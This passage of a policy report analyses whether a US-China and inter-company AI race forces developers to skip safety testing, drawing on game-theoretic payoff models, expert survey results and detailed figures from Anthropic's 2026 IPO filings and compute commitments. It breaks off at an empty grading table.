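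He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate hard. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down. But the pause would use up the American lead before anyone knew whether China would agree. If China stalled for six months, the United States would have much less to bargain with.

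Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants democracies to slow down only as far as their lead allows, keep the export controls, and seek safety coordination with China. His plan risks making China less willing to coordinate. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety depends on its lead divided by enmity, so if export controls raised both by a third, safety would not improve.

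A longer lead also helps only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down. On a visit to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down how big it had to be, and nobody had a clear answer. If every lead is judged too small, further export controls will not create more time for safety work.

### Could the two governments check each other?

A deal between the two governments would be harder to check than one between American companies, because no court or auditor has authority in both countries. In a June report quoted by Goldstein, Anthropic said that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that nuclear verification took decades to build. Goldstein thinks a pause could not be enforced without physically monitoring the chip supply chain.

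Inspectors could count chips and measure the power use of data centres, but their counts would have to be quite accurate. If they missed half of a country's computing power, that country could be about three months further ahead than they thought, which is half of the American lead. Nvidia announced on November 30 that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are. The technology is meant to stop smuggling, but inspectors could also use the data. But export controls push Chinese developers towards Huawei's chips, so a growing share of China's computing power will be impossible to count without the Chinese government's help.

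Goldstein doubts that China would join a pause, and thinks its interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American advantage. He was writing in June, before the September agreement, but nothing the two governments have agreed to since June would require either to admit inspectors. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. That cooperation could start with something less sensitive than counting each other's chips.

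### Grades: hostility partly met, pressure to hurry not met for short delays

The United States meets the hostility condition. Its leaders describe AI as a contest with one winner, and they tightened the chip controls in the same week as a friendly summit. The evidence on China is mixed, because its government stresses human control in official statements and most of its hostile acts have been retaliation. The overall grade should rise to "met" if China leaves the dialogue or starts a state programme to reach superintelligence first. It should fall to "not met" if the two governments share test results on unreleased models and the United States relaxes its controls in return for inspections.

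The rivalry with China does not stop American developers from delaying a release by up to about six months, because the best Chinese models are more than six months behind. A lead at the frontier typically lasts about seven weeks, so a developer that spends two more months on testing risks losing first place to another American company rather than a Chinese one. Smaller Chinese developers do have a reason to rush, but it is largely commercial, since they make no profit and have to keep releasing models to raise money.

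The grade for haste would be "met" for a slowdown that delayed American progress by much more than a year, unless China agreed to slow down too. It would also be "met" for short delays if a Chinese model came within two months of the best American one, or if the American government pressed a developer to skip tests because of China.

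## Whether talk of a race justifies or creates one

The rivalry with China gives American developers little reason to skip a few weeks of tests, but American companies and officials have cited it for years as a reason not to slow down. Critics say these companies and officials use the race as an excuse for things they want anyway, such as lighter regulation or government contracts. Critics also say that believing in a race creates one, because a developer that expects its rivals to rush will rush too, and its rivals will then do the same.

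The claim that talk of a race is an excuse needs different evidence from the claim that it creates one. If the race is an excuse, we would expect a company to ask for the same things whatever its rivals do, and to ignore measures that would help America win but cost the company money. If belief in a race creates one, we would expect rivals who would otherwise have gone more slowly to speed up because of what a company or government said. Showing that someone profits from talk of a race does not disprove the race, because a convenient argument can also be correct.

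### Who thinks the race is real

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race. The dangers they considered included corner-cutting on safety and a higher chance of conflict. They thought the talk of a race had some basis, since companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had just announced its ambitions. But they looked for other ways to describe AI development that might encourage collaboration.

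By 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh doubted that China was racing to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote his finding that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment supports the claim that it is. One of his co-authors reports in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that he calls the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction".

The article adds newer evidence about Chinese policy. The government's most comprehensive AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government also hasn't tried to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would require. The article also notes that Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put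 $13 billion into OpenAI. That comparison is weaker evidence, because a company that can't buy enough advanced chips will spend less even if it badly wants to win.

On the other side, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. He thinks only money and physical limits restrain them. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, also treats the contest between the two superpowers as a real security problem that traditional arms control is badly suited to solving.

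Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is about the Chinese government, so it doesn't contradict Ferguson's claim that companies are racing each other. The race between companies is the one that could lower developers' safety standards. Exaggerating the race between countries could still make the race between companies worse by giving governments a reason not to regulate.

### The race as an excuse

Transformer and Lawfare have collected statements from the past decade in which Americans cite China to support a policy or a request for money.

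| Date | Speaker | Claim | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, to American intelligence officials | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | To get billions of dollars in public funding for OpenAI |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, to the Senate | Limits on technologies such as facial recognition would put America behind China | To head off regulation after the Cambridge Analytica scandal |
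| 2024 | A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | A Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | To defeat the bill, which required safety tests before release |
| January 2025 | David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar | DeepSeek's R1 model showed that the race was very competitive | To defend Trump's repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI |
| May 2025 | Senator Ted Cruz | America should beat China by out-innovating it | To argue for light regulation |

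An American official later concluded that Altman's claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". The timing weakens Sacks's argument, because Trump repealed the order on the day DeepSeek released R1. R1 can hardly have been his reason, though Sacks may only have meant that it proved Trump right.

People use the race to support opposite policies, which is the best evidence that it is often an excuse. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic competes with Chinese models and Nvidia sells chips, so each draws the conclusion that suits its business. In its comments on the government's 2025 AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

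Transformer, the source of this evidence, has interests of its own. It discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic and also paid for some of the research bodies behind the export controls. But the article criticises that side too, and accepts that some people who talk about a race sincerely believe in one.

Officials have less to gain financially, so they are harder to accuse of making excuses. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America paused for safety, its people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of military systems and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was openly accepting less reliable systems in return for speed, and may well have been sincere.

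### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

People who fear the technology they are building make a different version of the argument. In September 2026, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers continue despite the risk of human extinction because of commercial incentives and a belief that their rivals are less responsible. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that he was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said Anthropic's staff "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

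The reasoning needs four premises.

1. Someone will build very powerful AI soon, whatever we do.
2. If we drop out, whoever takes our place will be less careful or will use the technology for worse ends.
3. Whoever gets there first will have lasting control over what happens next.
4. By taking part, we reduce the danger by more than we increase it by adding to the rush.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four assumptions behind the national version of the argument, and these roughly correspond to premises 1 to 3. Their list doesn't include premise 4, which people who make the argument seldom state.

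Premise 1 is doubtful as stated. Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, so if the leaders stopped, the others would take longer. But they could still get there eventually, so a weaker version of the premise is probably true.

Whether Premise 2 is true depends on which rival one has in mind. *Intelligence Rising* is a strategy game in which players act as governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a paper by the game's organisers, reports that players portray China as at least as diligent about safety as the United States, and the companies as less responsible than either. These results show only what players imagine, but they suggest that the premise is far from obvious even to people who have thought about it. Coxon thinks Anthropic understands the danger better than OpenAI does, but says neither is acting responsibly.

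Premise 3 assumes that a small lead is enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a developer might need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15, not just one level ahead. A rival falling behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. If progress became explosive, the leader might also lose control of its own systems, and then nobody would win. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the premise is self-defeating, because a technology that promised military dominance would also make the race to build it extremely dangerous by raising the risks of war and loss of control.

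Even if the first three premises are true, the argument still fails without premise 4. Suppose that the risk of disaster is 10 per cent if a careful developer wins and 20 per cent if anyone else does. If the careful developer stays out, the risk is 20 per cent. If it joins and has a 40 per cent chance of winning, the risk falls to 16 per cent:

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%.

But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry, and this adds 5 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total rises to 21 per cent. The careful developer has then made the world slightly more dangerous, despite being much more careful than its rivals. It reduces the total risk only if the risk added by hurrying is less than its chance of winning multiplied by the difference in risk, which is 4 points here. It can also reduce the risk if its example makes rivals more careful. The argument therefore depends on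 premise 4, which in turn depends on how rivals react.

### How expectations alone can start a race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma from the first section of this report and revise two of its payoffs. They lower the payoff for both sides racing from 2 to 1 because racing is so dangerous. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as when neither side races, because a decisive lead is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

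Strictly speaking, these numbers still favour racing. A side that races gets 3 if its rival holds back, the same as if it had held back too, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. With any doubt about the rival, racing is the better bet. Their case needs mutual restraint to be worth more than winning alone, and they do argue that cooperation would bring further benefits, such as shared safety research. Suppose those benefits raise the payoff from mutual restraint to 4. One company's payoffs are then:

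| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 4 | 0 |
| Company rushes | 3 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival waits, waiting is better when

4*p* > 3*p* + (1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* > 1/2.

Two companies that are each 60 per cent confident that the other will wait will both wait and get 4 each. If each is only 40 per cent confident, both will rush and get 1, even though the technology, the prize and the danger are the same. Each then sees its rival rush and concludes that it was right, though the rival would have waited if both had been a little more trusting. The fear of missing out in Choi and colleagues' model works in the same way.

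Talk of a race can lead a company to rush if it is already unsure of its rival. Suppose a company is 60 per cent confident that its rival will wait, and the rival's chief executive then declares that the industry is in a race. If a rival that intends to rush would say this 90 per cent of the time, and one that intends to wait would say it 60 per cent of the time to please investors and lobby the government, the company's confidence drops to 50 per cent. A second, independent sign of the same strength lowers it to 40 per cent, and the company rushes. A company that started out 90 per cent confident would still be at 80 per cent after both signs, and would wait.

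The more often companies use the race as an excuse, the less rivals can learn about their plans from what they say. If patient companies talked about a race as often as impatient ones, a sensible rival would ignore the talk. The complaint that race talk is an excuse therefore partly weakens the complaint that it creates a race, and vice versa. In the original prisoner's dilemma, more trust would not help, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

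There is some evidence that belief in a race keeps it going, but less that talk started it. Marks's account of developers' motives is direct testimony about this belief, but he doesn't say how much it adds to the commercial incentives. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 complained about the new American AI plan, which opened by saying that the United States was in a race for "global dominance". The participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's impression, and it doesn't show that any Chinese developer went faster.

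Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and China's responses reinforce each other. But losing access to chips hurts a Chinese developer regardless of what anyone says about a race, so this pattern is better evidence about the effects of hostile acts than about the effects of talk.

### Zarkesh's letter

The most detailed argument that belief sped up the race is in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and left around August 2026. He says he left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

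By his account, Anthropic began with the sincere belief that people who understand the risks of AGI should be the ones building it. Staff who think the company will do more good than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

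Zarkesh thinks Anthropic sped up the race in three ways: it advanced the frontier, Chinese developers learned from its models through distillation, and its success pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improvement. If he is right, premise 4 fails for Anthropic, the company that has relied on it most.

He also explains why the belief might persist even if wrong. Anthropic justifies its speed by saying it can't trust others to lead, so a kinder view of its rivals would make its own work harder to defend. Staff who see themselves as altruists have a personal reason to avoid that view.

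The two-company example shows what this bias could do. In November, OpenAI published its models' perplexity figures, which Zarkesh calls "a true olive branch" because laboratories guard such information closely. Suppose a rival is 40 per cent confident that OpenAI would wait. If the rival thinks a patient company would publish the figures 60 per cent of the time and an impatient one only 20 per cent, its confidence rises to 67 per cent and it should wait too. If it suspects OpenAI likes the measure because it favours OpenAI, and so thinks an impatient company would publish 50 per cent of the time, its confidence rises only to 44 per cent and it should still rush. Zarkesh admits that the suspicion may be justified.

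His account of Anthropic's culture is more convincing than his claim about its effect on the race. He saw the culture from the inside, but nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have gone without Anthropic, and they had strong commercial reasons to hurry anyway. He also gives Anthropic considerable credit for recent sacrifices, including delaying its next big training run. A company ruled by the belief he describes would find such sacrifices hard to make.

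Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly by early December. Four days after the letter, Amodei asked for a law that would slow all developers, including his own company. That counts somewhat against Zarkesh's worry that Anthropic would struggle to support rules that weaken its competitive position, but holding all developers to the same pace also protects whichever is ahead. A better test would be whether Anthropic accepts a measure that it thinks favours OpenAI.

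Coxon also rejects the idea that a developer might as well carry on because "it's happening anyway". According to Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he is optimistic about coordination and thinks the Hugging Face break-in may make American laboratories more willing to sign pacing agreements.

### What 272 experts think

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for an advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

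Its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant any of the following: more than a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion, or comparable damage to society.

If companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the experts thought the chance would fall to about 7 per cent. That drop of about 10 percentage points was among the largest for any risk. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fell by about as much, from roughly 21 to 12 per cent. The experts apparently think practical measures could do a lot to calm the race. But Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk with a high starting estimate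 has more room to fall. The survey also did not specify the efforts, so each expert may have imagined something different.

The drop does not show whether better expectations or better incentives would produce it. Saeri and colleagues favour incentives, arguing that slowing down hurts the developer that does it but benefits society, which makes the situation more like a prisoner's dilemma than a misunderstanding. Their survey also measures opinion, including that of the people who raised the alarm about race talk. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a co-author and Cave took part, though two people out of 272 can't have moved the averages much.

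### Grade: partly met, but not a seventh condition

Belief should not count as a seventh condition, because the grades for the other six already cover most of it. Belief in an enormous prize is part of the rewards for being first, and belief that a rival's victory would be a disaster is part of hostility. The grades don't cover whether developers expect each other to hold back, but that expectation can change the outcome only when the payoffs allow both rushing and holding back.

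"Partly met" is a fair judgment for this remaining part. Staff at Anthropic say distrust of rivals helps keep the company racing, and Altman has said he doesn't know whether Anthropic's work is safe. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have publicly supported a slowdown, and OpenAI has given up some of its secrecy without waiting for the others. There is much less evidence about what people inside Google, Meta and xAI expect of their rivals.

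The grade should rise to "met" if internal documents show that a leading developer cut its tests because it expected a rival to rush, and that the rival had been planning to wait. It should fall to "not met" if Anthropic and Google publish figures comparable to OpenAI's and all three then slow down before any law requires it.

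## Whether developers can afford to be careful

A developer that trusts its rivals to wait may still rush if waiting would bankrupt it. Of the six conditions in the first section, thin finances has the weakest sourcing, because it rests mostly on an inference about how a company near failure behaves. The evidence on company finances is now much better, at least for Anthropic, which published its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. OpenAI has so far filed for its listing only confidentially, so its figures come mainly from press reports.

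### Why a poor company takes more risks

Suppose a company can spend $10 million on tests that cut the chance of a $200 million accident by 10 percentage points. The tests save a rich company $20 million on average, so it pays for them. A company worth $50 million cannot lose more than that, so the tests save it only $5 million on average and it skips them, though its managers may be just as conscientious.

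A company with four months of cash cannot survive a six-month delay, however dangerous its new model looks. More cash gives a company time to wait and something to lose, but it does not make the company want to wait. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that extra money can make a crowded race more dangerous.

Five terms cover most of what an assessor needs. The gross margin in this table comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and the cash flow comes from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026).

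| Term | What it measures | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | The share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers | About 85% |
| Operating margin | The share left after all running costs, including research | −4% |
| Cash burn | How much more cash goes out than comes in | None, since $3.45 billion more came in than went out |
| Runway | How long the cash would last at the current burn | No limit, because there was no burn |
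| Purchase commitments | Payments a company has promised its suppliers, often whether or not it uses what it ordered | $587 billion at the end of June, including leases |

A company pays for safety research out of the revenue left after the cost of serving its customers, so gross margin shows how much each sale can contribute. Whether it can afford a delay depends on how long its cash will last after it has paid what it owes suppliers. Operating margin is a poor guide to either, because a company can make an operating loss by spending heavily on research, including safety research.

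### What Anthropic earns and what it has in the bank

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and made an operating loss of $0.7 billion. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments.

If an investor lends $1 billion and can swap the loan for shares that later become worth $10 billion, the company records a $9 billion loss without spending any money. Anthropic's loss therefore mostly reflects investors' higher valuation of the company. Muppidi and Hirsch call the charge "one-time", but it also appeared in each of the three previous years and reached $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

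At the end of June, Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *Anthropic has more cash than Nvidia and Apple combined*. Tully gives a total of $122 billion, but the two amounts add up to $131.7 billion. Running the company cost $17 billion in the first half of the year, a rate of $34 billion a year. If every customer had left on July 1 and costs had stayed the same, the money would have lasted almost four years.

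That estimate was out of date within three months. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that third-quarter revenue rose to $16.96 billion, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. Its costs for the quarter were therefore $17.5 billion, slightly more than for the whole first half. At that rate, the cash it held in June would last less than two years without revenue.

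Anthropic blames the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power that it rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. It also recorded a $2 billion non-cash expense for matching donations. These interim accounts are unaudited.

### How much it has promised to pay

Under the purchase commitment in its contract with Amazon, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036 and pay the difference if it uses less, according to Mint's *Explained*. It can get out only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract.

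Reports of Anthropic's total commitments range from $441 billion to more than $900 billion, mainly because they count different contracts at different dates.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $441 billion | The 70% of seven contracts worth $630 billion that Anthropic cannot cancel | Tully's calculation from the October prospectus |
| $518 billion | Expected spending with six partners | A leaked September draft |
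| Over $600 billion | Expected spending with more partners | A leaked October draft |
| About $800 billion | Everything the listed contracts could cost, including those Anthropic can cancel | Journalists' tallies from the October prospectus |
| $895.4 billion | All signed purchase commitments and leases | Anthropic's amendment of November 2 |
| $900.9 billion | The same, updated | Anthropic's amendment of November 10 |

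CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* lists $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $161.2 billion for equipment leases related to Broadcom. These add up to about $414 billion, the 80 per cent of the leaked $518 billion total that Anthropic must largely pay whatever happens. The rest is up to $84.5 billion for xAI and about $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD.

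The Tribune's *Anthropics confidential IPO filing reveals USD 80.7 billion H1 loss* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report on the October draft, which included up to $86 billion for two more cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. That amount brings the total to $604 billion, which probably explains the "over $600 billion" figure.

The published accounts support the larger figures. Anthropic had $587 billion of leases and minimum payments at the end of June. It then signed or amended contracts worth about $245 billion, bringing the total to about $832 billion. Further contracts and revisions probably make up most of the gap to $895.4 billion. For example, Anthropic raised its commitment to Google by almost $7 billion in the week between its first two public filings.

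Anthropic may not have to pay all of this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate. The other $682 billion is the best available estimate of Anthropic's firm commitments, so $441 billion is too low for the company as a whole. The table's figures also exclude contracts worth a further $150 billion to $175 billion, because these set no fixed amount (National Law Review, *Anthropic’s S-1*, 2026).

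The June cash would cover only 15 per cent of the $900.9 billion, but the payments are spread out until 2045, so their timing matters more than the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. If the second figure includes the first, Anthropic has to pay an average of about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, far more than its present revenue of about $68 billion a year.

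### What the November share sale changed

On November 18, Anthropic and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) calls it the biggest stock market listing ever. *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (Hindustan Times) puts Anthropic's portion of the proceeds at about $79.4 billion. Together with the June cash, that makes $211 billion.

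The figure may well be higher. The underwriters can buy another $12.2 billion of shares, and Anthropic also arranged to sell $26 billion privately to business partners, including Google and Nvidia. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* includes this private sale in the $81.3 billion, while Observer treats it as separate.

Observer is probably right. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the underwriters' option covers 147 million shares, exactly 15 per cent of 980 million. Such options normally cover up to 15 per cent of the public offering alone. If the private sale was separate, Anthropic has closer to $237 billion.

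Even $211 billion would easily cover the cost of a late release. In the example from the section on being first, giving up seven weeks of having the best model would cost Anthropic about $1.9 billion, or less than 1 per cent of its cash. Losing a fifth of its sales for a whole year would cost about $14 billion, or 6 to 7 per cent.

A lasting end to growth would be much harder to survive. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year and cash costs other than computing power stayed at their third-quarter rate of about $22 billion a year, Anthropic would lose about $25 billion in the year to September 2027 and $71 billion a year after that. Its $211 billion would run out around the spring of 2030. This assumes it raises no more money, cancels nothing and buys no computing power beyond what it has already ordered.

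To avoid losing money in those later years, Anthropic would need about $139 billion of annual revenue, twice its current revenue. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks it needs hundreds of billions to recoup its spending. Anthropic doubled its revenue in much less than a year in 2026, so neither target is absurd. But the contracts depend on continued growth, which Anthropic would put at risk by slowing down alone for a long time. If every developer slowed down together, customers would have no better models to switch to, and sales of existing models could keep growing.

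### OpenAI depends on its investors

OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, or about 2.6 times its revenue. It has published no audited accounts to check these figures against. Its costs may include non-cash items, as Anthropic's do, so the $21 billion gap may not equal the cash it burned.

OpenAI reportedly forecasts that it will keep spending more cash than it takes in until 2030. If that gap stayed at $21 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, OpenAI would need about $105 billion from investors or lenders. The gap could easily grow as OpenAI buys more computing power, or shrink if revenue rises faster.

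The 2025 figures could also be misleading by now. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was three times its quarterly average for 2025. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025 to earn $4.6 billion, but it made its first operating profit two quarters later. There is no comparable evidence that OpenAI has become profitable.

For the moment, OpenAI can raise money by selling shares. At the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking in November, selling 2 per cent of the company would raise $25 billion, more than the whole gap in 2025. This gives OpenAI financial slack, but it is less dependable than cash in the bank because investors may refuse to buy when OpenAI most needs the money, such as after a serious accident or a failed model. OpenAI has also postponed its listing until at least 2027.

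If a seven-week delay cost OpenAI a fifth of its sales, the company would lose about $1.1 billion, which would add only 5 per cent to a loss the size of the reported 2025 gap. OpenAI could therefore probably afford a short delay too, unless it made investors doubt that the company could keep up.

### Developers with other income, and developers without it

Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising profits. At the end of June, Alphabet, Google's parent, was one of only two American companies outside banking with more cash than Anthropic. Meta had less cash than Anthropic, but its profitable business brings in more every month, so it does not need its AI models to make money soon.

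In June, Google was planning to raise $80 billion to expand its AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). If Google can raise that much, it can afford to spend more on safety, but the plan also shows that its planned spending is outgrowing even its large income. The audited annual accounts of Google and Meta show that these parent companies are rich, but not what a frontier model costs or earns, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the money their safety teams could get.

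xAI relies on its owner, SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion when it listed in June. It also has a valuable customer in Anthropic, which may pay it up to $84.5 billion for computing power through 2029. Anthropic can cancel most of this with 90 days' notice, starting in 2027. If Anthropic had to save money during a slowdown, this contract would be one of the easiest to cut, and xAI would lose income at the same moment. The rivals' finances are therefore less independent than they look.

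The Chinese developers' finances vary even more. Alibaba can support its models with profits from online shopping, much as Google does with advertising. Zhipu relies on investors and had raised about $2 billion in total, according to the figures in the previous section. That would cover about six weeks of Anthropic's computing bill at its rate in the first half of 2026. Zhipu spends far less, but thin finances are still a more serious worry for unprofitable companies like it than for any of the American five.

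### Price cuts

Price competition could make rich developers poorer. Anthropic said Opus 5.5, released in September, did the same task for about 40 per cent less than Opus 5. The price per unit of billable work fell by 20 per cent, so the new model must also need about a quarter less of that work per task (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6).

Suppose the old model earned $100 for a batch of tasks that cost $15 to serve, in line with Anthropic's average gross margin of 85 per cent. The new model earns $60 for the same batch. If the serving cost fell only because each task needs less work, it would be $11.25, and the margin would fall to 81 per cent. To keep the margin at 85 per cent, Anthropic would have to cut the cost to $9. It told investors that it made the change "while preserving our margins", which would mean it also found a cheaper way to run the model.

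OpenAI's fivefold price cut in July shows how much worse a price war could be. A company with Anthropic's margin keeps $85 of every $100 in sales. If it copied the cut without reducing its costs, it would charge $20 for the same tasks and keep $5. It would then have to do 17 times as many of these tasks to have as much left for research, including safety research. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the cut affected its own margin, since it may have made the model much cheaper to run first.

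Price cuts show little sign yet of having hurt Anthropic. Its operating margin, adjusted mainly for shares given to staff and for donations, fell from about 19 per cent in the second quarter to 15 per cent in the third, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). But the September cuts came too late in the quarter to explain much of that fall, and expensive short-term computing power is enough to account for it. Anthropic warns that its margins may shrink when new hardware arrives before the sales to pay for it.

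### Whether the money reaches safety

A developer that can afford caution might still spend its money on going faster. Outsiders can't test for this by comparing its safety budget before and after it becomes rich, because, as discussed earlier, there are no audited safety budgets.

Anthropic's prospectus comes closest to showing what a developer spends on safety research. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its computing bill, but Tom's Hardware estimates from the prospectus that at least 66 per cent ($5.9 billion) of the first-half bill went on training, research and internal use, at most 27 per cent on paying customers, and up to 7 per cent on free access to Claude. Safety research is part of the 66 per cent, but there is no separate figure for it.

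The only large sum Anthropic has committed to safety is at least $1 billion over five years, announced alongside Accenture. Anthropic earned more than that in interest on its cash in the first half of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch, and could clearly afford to double the commitment. Hiring 500 more safety researchers at an illustrative $2 million each per year would cost $1 billion a year, or 1.5 per cent of its present revenue.

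Computing power is harder to spare. Anthropic says "customer demand exceeds available compute", so its safety researchers and customers compete for the same chips. In the first half of the year, each dollar spent serving customers brought in almost $7 of revenue. Moving $100 million of computing power from customers to safety research could therefore cost Anthropic about $680 million in sales. Taking it from training instead wouldn't reduce current sales, but it would slow work on the next model.

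However, Anthropic found $5 billion of extra computing power in one quarter when it was willing to pay a high price. It could have rented another tenth of that amount for safety research for roughly $500 million. The scarcity of computing power makes caution more expensive than it appears from the accounts, but still affordable.

Critics can reasonably object that investors gave the developers this money to win a race, so managers are not free to spend it on caution. Some of the money does come with such conditions. Amazon has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in $5 billion instalments, each dependent on Anthropic reaching a target for computing capacity. Several of the partners in the private share sale also sell Anthropic its chips or cloud services and would lose future business if Anthropic stopped growing.

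However, Amazon's loan is small next to $211 billion, and Anthropic's shareholders have unusually little power to demand speed. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The seven founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. This structure makes it hard for investors to stop Anthropic's leaders from spending the money on safety, but also hard for outsiders to make them spend it that way.

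The long contracts also matter less to this argument than they seem to. Anthropic has to pay Amazon whether or not it uses the computing power, so pausing a training run would save it very little. But a minimum payment doesn't require Anthropic to use the chips for a bigger model, so safety researchers could use them during a pause.

The intentions of Anthropic's leaders are less clear. After the share sale, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models, and said that the money strengthened the company's resolve. Mowshowitz got a different impression from the prospectus, which he thinks plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also thinks the company does not intend to slow down alone. Neither statement is strong evidence of what the leaders intend, because a company has reason to sound less cautious when it is asking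 for money than when it has just received it.

Anthropic estimates that between 5 and 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) suggests that these probably include rival developers training on Claude's answers. Anthropic has been trying to stop this training, so it is willing to lose some revenue. This shows that it can afford to turn customers away, but not that it would do so for safety alone, because shutting out rivals also protects its lead.

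### Grade: not met for short delays, partly met for long ones

This condition is met if developers have too little money to be careful, so "not met" is the good result. The table separates a delay of a few months from a slowdown of several years by one company alone.

| Developer | A few months | Several years alone | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
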